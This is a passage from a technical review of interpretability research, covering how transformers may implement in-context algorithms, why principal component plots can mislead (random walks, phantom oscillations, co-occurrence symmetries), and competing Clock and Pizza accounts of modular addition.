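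Transformers can also be constructed to implement many different algorithms, so the existence of a construction does not favour any one of them. Akyürek and colleagues gave one construction for a gradient step and another for exact ridge regression that adds one example at a time, and said that these show what a transformer can "implement (though not necessarily learn)". *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares formula directly, without iterating, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) does the same for masked attention. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that each algorithm needs particular weights, and that whether training reaches them is a separate question.

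### Objections to the gradient-descent account

The proposal that layers perform gradient steps still has support. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives an approximate match between K layers and K gradient steps, under an idealized assumption about very long inputs. But the speed Fu and colleagues measured is evidence against the proposal, at least for plain gradient descent in deep softmax networks.

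Another objection is that a regression algorithm should work on any regression problem, but trained transformers often fail outside their training distribution. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), the transformers' errors rose sharply when the distribution changed, while classical polynomial regression remained exact. Giannou and colleagues saw similar failures when they moved one coordinate of the test input beyond its usual range.

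Such failures don't always count against an iterative method. Gradient descent with a fixed step size also breaks down if the inputs become too large. With η = 0.2, S = 12 would multiply the error by −1.4 at every step. A more telling test changes the answers y and keeps the spread of the inputs fixed. Gradient descent that starts from zero is linear in y, so doubling every answer doubles its prediction and doesn't change the speed of convergence. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) ran this test on a 12-layer transformer, keeping the singular values of the input matrix fixed. The transformer was more brittle than gradient descent when the answers changed, and the paper concludes that it was not running a standard numerical algorithm. Newton's method is also linear in y, so the result counts equally against the Newton account.

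These comparisons may not apply to language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argued that real language models learning from examples in a prompt do not behave as if gradient descent had fine-tuned them, contrary to what some researchers had concluded.

### A proof that training finds the power method

In *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026) prove that these models learn the power method through training. The task is to find the direction in which a set of data vectors varies most, which is the leading eigenvector of XXᵀ when the columns of X are the data. The power method starts from a random vector a, multiplies it by XXᵀ, rescales it to length one and repeats. The component along the leading eigenvector grows fastest and eventually dominates.

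The network is a looped transformer, meaning that every layer uses the same weights. It has linear attention, no MLPs, and a layer normalization that divides each vector by its length. Wu and colleagues show that during training by gradient descent, every layer replaces a with

(I + ρXXᵀ)a, rescaled to length one,

where I is the identity matrix and ρ is a number that depends on the weights. The I comes from the residual stream. As training continues, ρ grows without limit, so the I term becomes negligible and each layer approaches one exact step of the power method. The training objective scores only the final output and never mentions the power method.

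Layer normalization is essential to this. Without it, even a layer trained to imitate one step of the power method ends up with a finite ρ, and the leftover identity term I slows convergence. If the two largest eigenvalues are 2 and 1, each exact power step multiplies the unwanted component, relative to the leading one, by 1/2, while a step with ρ = 1 multiplies it by 2/3.

The theorem is much stronger than a construction, but it covers a narrow case. It assumes specially chosen starting weights and data whose distribution is unchanged by any rotation. Under these conditions, most of the weights stay at zero throughout training, and the rest form two blocks, each a multiple of the identity. Training therefore changes only two numbers, whose product is ρ. At any positive ρ, the network performs power iteration on the matrix I + ρXXᵀ. It would therefore be more accurate to say that training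 turns a slow version of the power method into the standard one than to say, as Wu and colleagues do, that gradient descent selects the power method from many possible mechanisms.

The experiments used ordinary stochastic gradient descent on finite datasets and matched the predicted weight pattern and growth rate, but training started from the same special weights. The proof guarantees that the learned update works on differently distributed data, provided the data vectors have length one and the starting vector is not orthogonal to the leading direction. Trained regression transformers have not shown comparable generality.

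### Hidden Markov models in pretrained language models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked for a known algorithm in language models that nobody had trained on the task. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each one. Dai and colleagues gave sequences of these symbols to 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and compared their next-symbol predictions with those of several candidates:

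- **Linear n-gram** predicts from the last n symbols, using weights fitted to the sequence so far.
- **Non-linear n-gram** does the same with a separate feature for each combination of the last n symbols.
- **Spectral** methods count single symbols, pairs and triples, and use the counts to update a belief about the hidden state.
- **Baum–Welch** repeatedly re-estimates the parameters of the hidden Markov model.

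An "oracle" given the true parameters made the best possible predictions. Across 75 settings, the language models generally approached the oracle as the sequences grew longer, but no candidate algorithm matched them in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it already did well on short sequences, where the language models were still improving. They then showed that a transformer could implement each of the remaining candidates, but this again did not show which one the models used.

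The probed model was Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations. The probe reduces a layer's activations to their k leading principal components, then uses ridge regression on those components to predict an intermediate value from a candidate algorithm. In a setting with three hidden states and k = 9, the probe could recover the oracle's belief about the hidden state from early layers (0–3) and late ones (20–26). With k = 243, it could do so almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

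As a causal test, they patched activations in 1,024 pairs of sequences, in three increasingly specific ways. They swapped the whole activation at the current position, then only its k leading components, and finally made only the smallest change that would make the probe output the other sequence's value. They scored each method by the share of pairs in which the model's top prediction became the one implied by the new value.

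When the latest symbol almost revealed the hidden state, swapping in the value from a bigram predictor (which uses only the latest symbol) worked nearly as well as swapping in the oracle's belief. When the state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the bigram value was still easy to read, but swapping it in had essentially no effect. Across the two settings, the n-gram predictions had the strongest effect of the non-oracle candidates. In the noisy setting, swapping failed in layers 0–2, even though the probe already read the oracle's belief well there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable, but even swapping the whole activation failed.

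Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". The evidence for the finite window is reasonably good, since the causal test could have favoured the spectral candidate but did not. The evidence for the gradient-descent part is weaker. For the n-gram candidate, they swapped its predicted next-symbol scores, which are close to the model's own output and so give little evidence of how the model computed it. They probed for the fitted weights behind those scores but did not swap them. The probe's error was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and fell again towards the end. If successive layers were fitting the weights by gradient steps, the error should have fallen steadily.

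## Principal component plots and the patterns they can create

Researchers looking for signs of an algorithm often start with a principal component plot, because an activation with thousands of coordinates can't be drawn directly. These plots are quick to make and can be striking, but they are weak evidence about algorithms. Principal component analysis (PCA) can produce a clean curve from random numbers. A shape can also reflect the statistics of the training data and have little to do with how the network computes its answer. The plot may also fail to show a quantity that the network does use.

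### How the plots are made

Suppose a researcher records N activations at one layer, each with d coordinates. PCA then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from each one, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero. Call the resulting N × d matrix A.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = AᵀA/N and find its eigenvectors v(1), v(2) and so on, in decreasing order of their eigenvalues λ(1), λ(2) and so on.
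3. Project each centred activation a onto the first two or three eigenvectors. Its coordinate on component k is the dot product a·v(k).
4. Work out each component's share of the variance, which is λ(k) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

If four activations have the coordinates (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 4), their average is (3, 3) and the centred points are (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The covariance matrix has 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, which gives eigenvalues of 4.5 and 0.5. The first component runs along (1, 1) and has 90% of the variance, while the second runs along (1, −1) and has the other 10%. A plot of the first component alone would put the first two points together at −2.1 and the last two together at 2.1.

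PCA is also a method of compression. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a search for the linear encoding and decoding that reconstruct the data with the smallest squared error. That objective doesn't include the task, so how much a direction matters for the answer doesn't affect its rank.

PCA also uses only averages and covariances, which very different data can share. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with three datasets that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

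Several choices by the person making the plot affect what it looks like. The components describe variation among the chosen inputs, so if one kind of input dominates the sample, they mostly describe variation within that kind. Fitting the components separately at each layer gives every layer its own axes, while fitting them jointly on all layers may let changes between layers obscure the differences between inputs. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so two layers with mirror-image plots may represent the inputs in the same way. Colouring the points can only reveal properties that someone thought to colour by.

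The pattern also depends on which components are plotted. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the first two components of one network's embeddings form a circle because both are waves of frequency 35. The third and fourth components, both of frequency 8, form another circle. Plotting the first against the third mixes the two frequencies and shows no circle.

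Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are less suitable for comparing distances. Both are designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours and put little weight on how far apart distant points are. t-SNE, for example, converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves the points in the plot until the new probabilities resemble the original ones. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them therefore mean little, and a continuous path can break into separate clusters. PCA, by contrast, is a projection, so it can shrink the distance between two activations but never enlarge it.

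### Smooth curves from random steps

A random walk is a path whose steps go in random directions, each independent of the ones before. A walk in two dimensions looks like a scribble, but the principal component plot of a walk in hundreds of dimensions is a smooth arc. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) explains why.

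Let x(t) be the position of a random walk after t of n steps, each scaled to a length of about one. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two different steps is close to zero. The positions x(10) and x(25) share their first 10 steps, so their dot product is about 10. In general, the dot product of two positions is about the number of steps they share, whatever the directions of those steps. PCA coordinates depend only on these dot products, so every such walk gives nearly the same plot, apart from reflections.

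Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then write the walk as X = S⁻¹R, where R contains the steps and S⁻¹ is the matrix that takes running sums. After centring, the matrix of dot products depends only on S, and for long walks its eigenvectors are cosine waves. The walk's coordinate on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the corresponding eigenvalue is

½ [1 − cos(πk/n)]⁻¹ ≈ n²/(π²k²).

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k has a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

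| Component | Coordinate over the course of the walk | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes from one end of its range to the other | 61% |
| 2 | Goes to the other end and back | 15% |
| 3 | Crosses its range three times | 7% |
| 4 | Crosses its range four times | 4% |

Plotting one of these waves against another gives a Lissajous curve. The first two components make a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and the first and third make an S-shaped cubic. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula almost perfectly. The same curves appear even if some step directions are more likely than others, as long as the steps average zero and vary in many more dimensions than there are steps. If the steps share a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before.

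A transformer's residual stream is also a running sum, usually with far more dimensions than layers. For 28 perpendicular steps of equal length, one for each layer of Qwen-3-1.7B, the first three principal components already account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. A real network's updates vary in length and are not independent, so its plot will not match these figures exactly. But even without knowing what the network computes, one should expect roughly a smooth arc with the layers in order.

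Such an arc is easy to over-interpret, because a random walk produces the same patterns without computing anything. The first component changes steadily from the first layer to the last, which looks like an iterative method's estimate approaching the answer. The second moves one way until the middle layers and then returns, which looks like an intermediate result that the network computes and later discards.

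*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) plotted final-token activations from three language models and found smooth curves with the points in layer order. It describes its method as the first to reveal this "layer-aligned geometric trajectory". But these activations are a running sum of the layers' updates, so the curves would be smooth and ordered anyway. The common path that different prompts followed is more informative, since independent walks would head in different directions. Still, it shows only that the network adds similar updates to different prompts.

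*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023), the paper Dyer and Kording were commenting on, showed that random walks are only one source of wave-like components. They also appear when signals are merely smooth, or when the same signal occurs at slightly different times. The explanation for smooth signals is simplest when the covariance between two points depends only on the distance between them, because the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are then sine and cosine waves, whatever produced the data. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link to Fourier analysis for physical systems on a lattice.

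*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of timing with a simple example. Suppose neuron i responds with a(i)z(t + τ(i)), where z is a single bell-shaped signal and τ(i) is a small time shift. To a first approximation, this equals

a(i)z(t) + a(i)τ(i)z′(t).

PCA therefore finds a second component shaped like the derivative z′, although there is only one signal. The same could happen in a transformer if some coordinates changed a layer or two later than others. Someone might then report two successive steps of an algorithm where there was only one.

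Statisticians have known about these shapes for decades. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) trace the "horseshoe" to Kendall's 1970 work on putting archaeological finds in order. They also mention a survey that divided Belgium into 10-kilometre squares and recorded ecological factors in each. The plot of the survey data had a pronounced horseshoe, and the underlying gradient closely followed altitude. The order of the squares along the horseshoe was informative, although we can learn little about Belgium from a bend like this one.

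### Testing a curve against a random walk

The Belgian example suggests that researchers should test these curves before dismissing them. One way is to compare the observed path with random ones. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a suitable null model for a path through layers, which keeps the length of every step but gives each one a random direction. It generates 1,000 such paths and compares them with the real one on two statistics:

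- The first is a count of how often successive steps meet at an angle below 80° or above 100°.
- The second is the total length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends.

In 2,048 dimensions, the angle between two random updates is nearly always within about 4° of a right angle. If many pairs of successive updates fell outside that range, it would show that the updates are related.

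Comparisons with random walks can give different results for different models. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression, counted how many principal components its paths needed to cover 99% of their variance. (These paths did not run through layers, but they were also running sums.) With a model of 135 million parameters, the paths needed 13.1 components, and random walks with the same step lengths needed 14.7. With a model of 360 million, the figures were 15.3 and 18.3. A random walk would therefore produce much of the apparent simplicity at this scale. With Llama-3.1-8B, the real paths needed 82.8 components and the random walks 51.3, so a plain random walk could not explain the real paths.

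An alternative is to shuffle the data, but this test can be too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026), which analyses networks trained to solve physics equations, notes that shuffling a quantity across grid points destroys its smoothness. Every smooth quantity in the study passed the shuffle test easily, so passing was weak evidence. *PhysSAE* instead compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. Shuffling the order of the layers would have the same fault, since any running sum is smoother than its shuffled version.

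*CANNs* (2026), a neuroscience toolkit, offers a gentler shuffle that shifts each neuron's recording in time by a different amount. This keeps each neuron's own pattern over time but breaks the coordination between neurons. It would work less well on transformer layers, because there are usually only a few dozen of them and a circular shift would put the last layer next to the first, so the null model with random directions suits them better.

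Some wave-like patterns are stronger than a well-matched null model predicts. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined how the image network InceptionV1 responds to curves at different orientations. The response contained a basic wave and waves that repeat two and three times per cycle. These higher harmonics were about a hundred times weaker in a null model with only the basic wave and a matched amount of noise. The noise therefore did not create them, though a later layer might not use them.

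Another check is an independent measurement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used PCA to follow how regression transformers changed over training. Because random walks also produce turning points in such plots, it treated the trend as meaningful only because the loss on out-of-distribution inputs showed the same trend. A Lissajous-like curve is compatible with real development as well as with noise, since the first component of a process that passes through stages may track progress through them, with the second turning near the middle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the path of the weights looked almost identical to a random walk, apart from extra variance along the first component, even though the network was learning to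 classify images.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence of principal components. They trained networks to predict binding energies and other properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. In PCA plots, the embeddings of these numbers formed a helix. Kitouni and colleagues knew about phantom oscillations and gave two arguments that the helix was not an example of them.

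Their first argument is that a few components are enough to run the network. They projected the activations onto the first k components, set the rest to zero, and passed the result through the remaining layers. A fairly small k recovered most of the original accuracy. This shows that the leading components contain information the network needs, but not that the shape they form in a plot means anything. The first two components of a random walk also account for 76% of its variance.

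The second argument is better. Phantom oscillations have a characteristic pattern, with one frequency per component, ordered from slowest to fastest. The embeddings also had features that this pattern does not predict, such as a split between even and odd proton numbers. Pairing effects produce such a split in real nuclei, so there is a good physical reason for the network to represent it.

Kitouni and colleagues also found stronger evidence than either argument provides by fitting a helix to the embeddings and changing its dimensions. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. The plot's role was to suggest this intervention.

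*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) also followed up a plot with an intervention. After finding a consistent path through the layers of a language model, it moved the residual stream to other points in the PCA space and let the remaining layers run. The state recovered better from changes at layers 7, 15 and 23 than from changes at layer 0. Changes at layer 31 were the most disruptive, as expected with so few layers left to respond. In a simple random walk, the updates don't depend on the current state, so a displaced path would stay displaced by the same amount. The recovery is therefore evidence against a simple random walk, but it does not show what the layers compute. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) likewise concludes that motion from layer to layer is not enough to determine the computation.

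A simpler precaution is to avoid taking measurements from the plots. *Representations in Motion* (2026) shows PCA plots for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but calculates its similarities and rotations from the full activations, so these measurements do not depend on what the projection keeps.

### Shapes that come from the data

A pattern can pass all these tests and still not come from an algorithm. For example, language models often represent the months of the year as a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives the same circle from how often words appear near one another. The circle may therefore not be a mechanism for calendar arithmetic, even though it looks like one.

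Their theory concerns word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j occur close together. The embeddings depend on the normalized co-occurrence

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

The entry of M for two words is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. For moderate values, it is close to the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)), a standard measure of association. Earlier work showed that training such a model gives each word a coordinate on component k equal to its entry in the k-th eigenvector of M, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

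Now suppose that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February go together about as often as June and July. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix for the months is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. With the months numbered m = 0 to 11, one pair of components is proportional to

cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12),

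which puts the months on a circle in calendar order. Further pairs go round two or more times a year. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. In that case, the wave with n cycles a year has an amplitude of √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls and the year has length 2. The slowest wave is the largest, so the circle appears in the first two components.

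Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts that they form open Lissajous curves like those from a random walk. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of language models. Because the circle of months appears even in word embedding models, which have no layers that could add months, finding it in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model does calendar arithmetic.

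One might expect the circle to depend on sentences that mention two months. To test this, Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from what was left. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot omitted May, presumably because the word has another meaning.)

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". The pairs of months make up only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, so deleting them barely changes the leading eigenvectors. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to reconstruct their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. So filtering a few revealing sentences out of a training set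 is a poor way to show that a network worked out a structure for itself.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from cycles to other symmetries. They prove that if a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence statistics of a set of words unchanged, the embeddings are made up of the group's irreducible representations, its smallest matrix building blocks. For a cyclic group, these are the sine and cosine waves that form the month circle.

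Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. The co-occurrence of two chords stays roughly the same when both are transposed or inverted. This symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix, and none of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order of the circle of fifths. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual chord positions was 0.98. In ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, it was 0.91.

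Storan and colleagues also reanalysed the activations of Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, for 188 stars and constellations. Two other researchers had found that these activations form a sphere resembling the night sky. The theory predicts further components that vary faster across the sky, and these appeared in five of the seven models examined. Word embeddings built from four astronomy books also formed a rough sphere, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels. The night sky is the weakest of the three cases. Storan and colleagues chose those books from 24 because their co-occurrences correlated with positions in the sky, so the selection favoured a match. A Wikipedia sample 130 times as long showed no such correlation. They acknowledge that their theorems cover word embeddings, and that applying them to a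 language model's activations is an empirical assumption.

Co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the circular arrangement of the months either. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, a language model's representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer. The model was therefore using context to improve the circle, which fixed word embeddings cannot do.

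We can also know where a shape comes from without knowing whether the network uses it. Karkada and colleagues point to studies in which language models add numbers using wave-like representations, and small networks trained on modular addition also compute with circles. A word embedding trained on similar text would be a useful null model for claims that a language model computes with such a shape. If both models contain the circle, showing that the language model calculates with it requires an intervention.

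### Computation that the plot leaves out

PCA can also hide a quantity the network uses. In the example with four activations, suppose the next layer computes the difference between the two coordinates. That difference depends entirely on the second component, which has only 10% of the variance and would be missing from a one-dimensional plot.

Training can produce much larger imbalances. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned two yes-or-no tasks at once from the same inputs, one based on an easy, linear feature and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network generalized perfectly on both tasks, and its final layer read both answers linearly from the last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of that hidden layer's variance, and the hard one for only about 5%. The first several principal components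 clearly separated the inputs by the easy feature but showed little trace of the hard one.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear feature can also have several representations that no linear map can convert into one another. For example, several different sets of boundaries can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", and a large network may use a mixture of them, which spreads the variance over more directions. This is a particular concern for algorithmic tasks, because intermediate values such as parity are highly nonlinear functions of the input.

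The imbalance also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Matching representations are therefore poor evidence that two networks run the same algorithm. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and in cases where one feature is more common in the data than another.

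In other cases, the dominant variance has nothing to do with the task. Kobak and colleagues analysed 832 neurons from monkeys that had to compare two vibrations and report which had the higher frequency. About 90% of the variance depended only on the time within the trial, not on the vibrations or the decision. Layer depth could similarly dominate a plot that pools all of a transformer's layers. Their alternative, demixed PCA, adds the known task variables to the objective to find components that separate them. It recovered components for the stimulus and the decision that ordinary PCA had mixed. But it can only separate variables that the researcher supplies, so it does not help discover an intermediate that nobody has thought of.

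Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show why keeping enough components to preserve the network's performance may not solve the problem. They trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion, and held back test inputs that required systematic generalization, rather than more examples like those in training. They then simplified the trained models' representations with dimensionality reduction and clustering, and compared the simplified models with the originals.

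The simplified models matched the originals more closely on familiar inputs than on held-back ones. Sometimes only the original generalized, and sometimes the simplified model generalized better. The second kind of error could be more misleading for someone trying to identify an algorithm, because a network might rely on a messy procedure that breaks on new inputs while its first few components look like a tidy algorithm that works on all inputs. Kitouni and colleagues' test of running a network on a few components is therefore more convincing when it includes inputs unlike the training data.

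More generally, analyzing only one layer's activations reveals features of those activations, which are not necessarily the features the model uses. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x² from an input x, and the next layer uses only one weighted combination of them, so no other combination affects the output. All ten neurons vary with x, and PCA ranks their combinations by variance, so identifying the one that matters requires looking at the next layer's weights.

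Activations can also have structure that the model does not use. If two inputs always lie on a curve in the data, the activations may lie on a curve as well, even if the network treats the inputs as unrelated. More activations of the same kind cannot show whether the model uses the structure, because that depends on what later layers do with it. Some methods therefore choose directions using weights, gradients or several layers at once.

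Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute with data without decrypting it. Lampinen and colleagues use it as an extreme example of how much a system's representations can differ from the computation it performs. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, which turns 3 into 27 and 5 into 26. Multiplying 27 by 26 and taking the remainder again gives 9, which is the encrypted form of 15. This multiplies 3 by 5 without 3, 5 or 15 appearing in the multiplication.

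Fully homomorphic encryption supports addition as well as multiplication, so it can carry out any computation on encrypted data. A plot of the intermediate values would look like noise to anyone without the key. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce a network that encrypts its intermediate values, but the example shows that a featureless plot can't rule out an algorithm.

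## Modular addition, where one circular plot fits several algorithms

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face (10 plus 3 is 1), is the best-studied case of reconstructing a learned algorithm, partly because a plot of the embeddings often seems to show the algorithm. The numbers lie on circles, in an order that would let a network add them by adding angles. The network forms these circles by learning to add, whereas word statistics alone can produce the circle of months. But a network can use a circle in more than one way, and researchers still disagree about how transformers use it.

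### The trigonometric algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Each input was a, b and an equals sign, and the training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized these pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

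The proposed algorithm uses several frequencies. For each one, let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. This places the numbers on a circle, with consecutive numbers k/113 of a full turn apart.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values using the identities cos w(a+b) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin w(a+b) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
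3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices compute cos w(a+b−c), which is a weighted sum of the two values from step 2.
4. The network adds up these cosines over all its frequencies to get the score, or logit, for c.

At the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would barely separate it from the highest-scoring wrong answers. With k = 1, for example, the next number would score 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the cosines leaves the right answer with a clearly higher total than the others.

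Nanda and colleagues tested this account on the weights as well as the activations. A Fourier transform of the embedding matrix showed only six large frequencies, and later layers used five of them significantly (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If the account is right, the matrix that converts MLP activations into scores should consist of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. Those ten directions reproduced the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. When the researchers projected the MLP activations onto each direction, a multiple of cos w(a+b) or sin w(a+b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

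They also ran ablations and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer more probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP activations halved the loss. Removing those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73). Similar ablations on earlier versions of the network showed that the algorithm formed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

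This is strong evidence for steps 1, 3 and 4. It is weaker for step 2, which requires multiplying a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Two of the four attention heads approximately computed such products, and 433 of the 512 MLP neurons closely fitted a formula that contains them. But the neurons apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and applying ReLU to a sum of waves also creates product terms. Finding these terms in the MLP therefore does not show that the network multiplied the two values.

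### Two ways to add on a circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the Clock and describes an alternative, the Pizza, that needs no multiplication. Both start from the same circular embedding. The sum 10 + 3 modulo 12 illustrates how they differ. With k = 1, the number n sits at an angle of 30n degrees.

The Clock adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which is the position of 1.

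The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. The number 10 is at (0.5, −0.866) and 3 is at (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which is about 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, which is again the position of 1.

The doubling works because of another identity:

½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2).

Similarly, (sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2). The midpoint therefore lies in the direction of half the sum of the angles wa and wb, or in the opposite direction if cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative. In the example, half the sum is 195° and the factor is cos 105° = −0.26, so the midpoint lies at 15°. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the direction of the full sum in both cases, because the half-turn becomes a full turn. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line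 look like slices of pizza.

A network can approximately double an angle using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. An MLP can easily compute absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For the midpoint above, |0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.095. The vector (0.183, 0.095) points to about 27°, which is closer to 1 than to any other number on the clock.

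The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

- Clock: cos w(a+b−c)
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the Pizza becomes unreliable when this distance is small. For 10 + 4, the two points are at 300° and 120°, directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 9 + 3. In both cases the Pizza gives every candidate a score of zero, so it cannot identify the correct answers, 2 and 0. With an odd modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. Modulo 59, the factor can fall to 0.027, and small errors elsewhere could then change the answer. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that a pair nearly opposite at one frequency is further from opposite at another.

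The circle is not evidence for either algorithm over the other, and there is a good argument that the task produces it. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, attribute the circle to two symmetries of addition (neither the order nor the grouping of the numbers matters) combined with a tendency towards low-dimensional representations. If they are right, any algorithm that respects these symmetries could have a circular plot. A network can also add correctly before the circle appears. In their training runs, in most cases the circle became visible only after test accuracy had reached 100% and the embeddings had then shrunk to fewer dimensions.

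### What separated the two models

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. Model A, the Pizza model, had constant attention, which adds up the two positions. Model B, the Clock model, had ordinary attention, where the weights depend on the input and multiply the values, so it could form products. One sentence in the paper swaps these two names. The embeddings of both models formed circles.

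| Measurement | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine similarity of the score's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over a sample of inputs and candidate answers. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so both gradients should be the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the gradients should generally differ.

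Model A's high gradient symmetry is weaker evidence than it looks. Constant attention gives the later layers only the sum of the two embeddings, apart from a residual connection, so the gradients would be nearly symmetric whatever algorithm Model A had learned. The result rules out the Clock, which the architecture had already made hard to implement.

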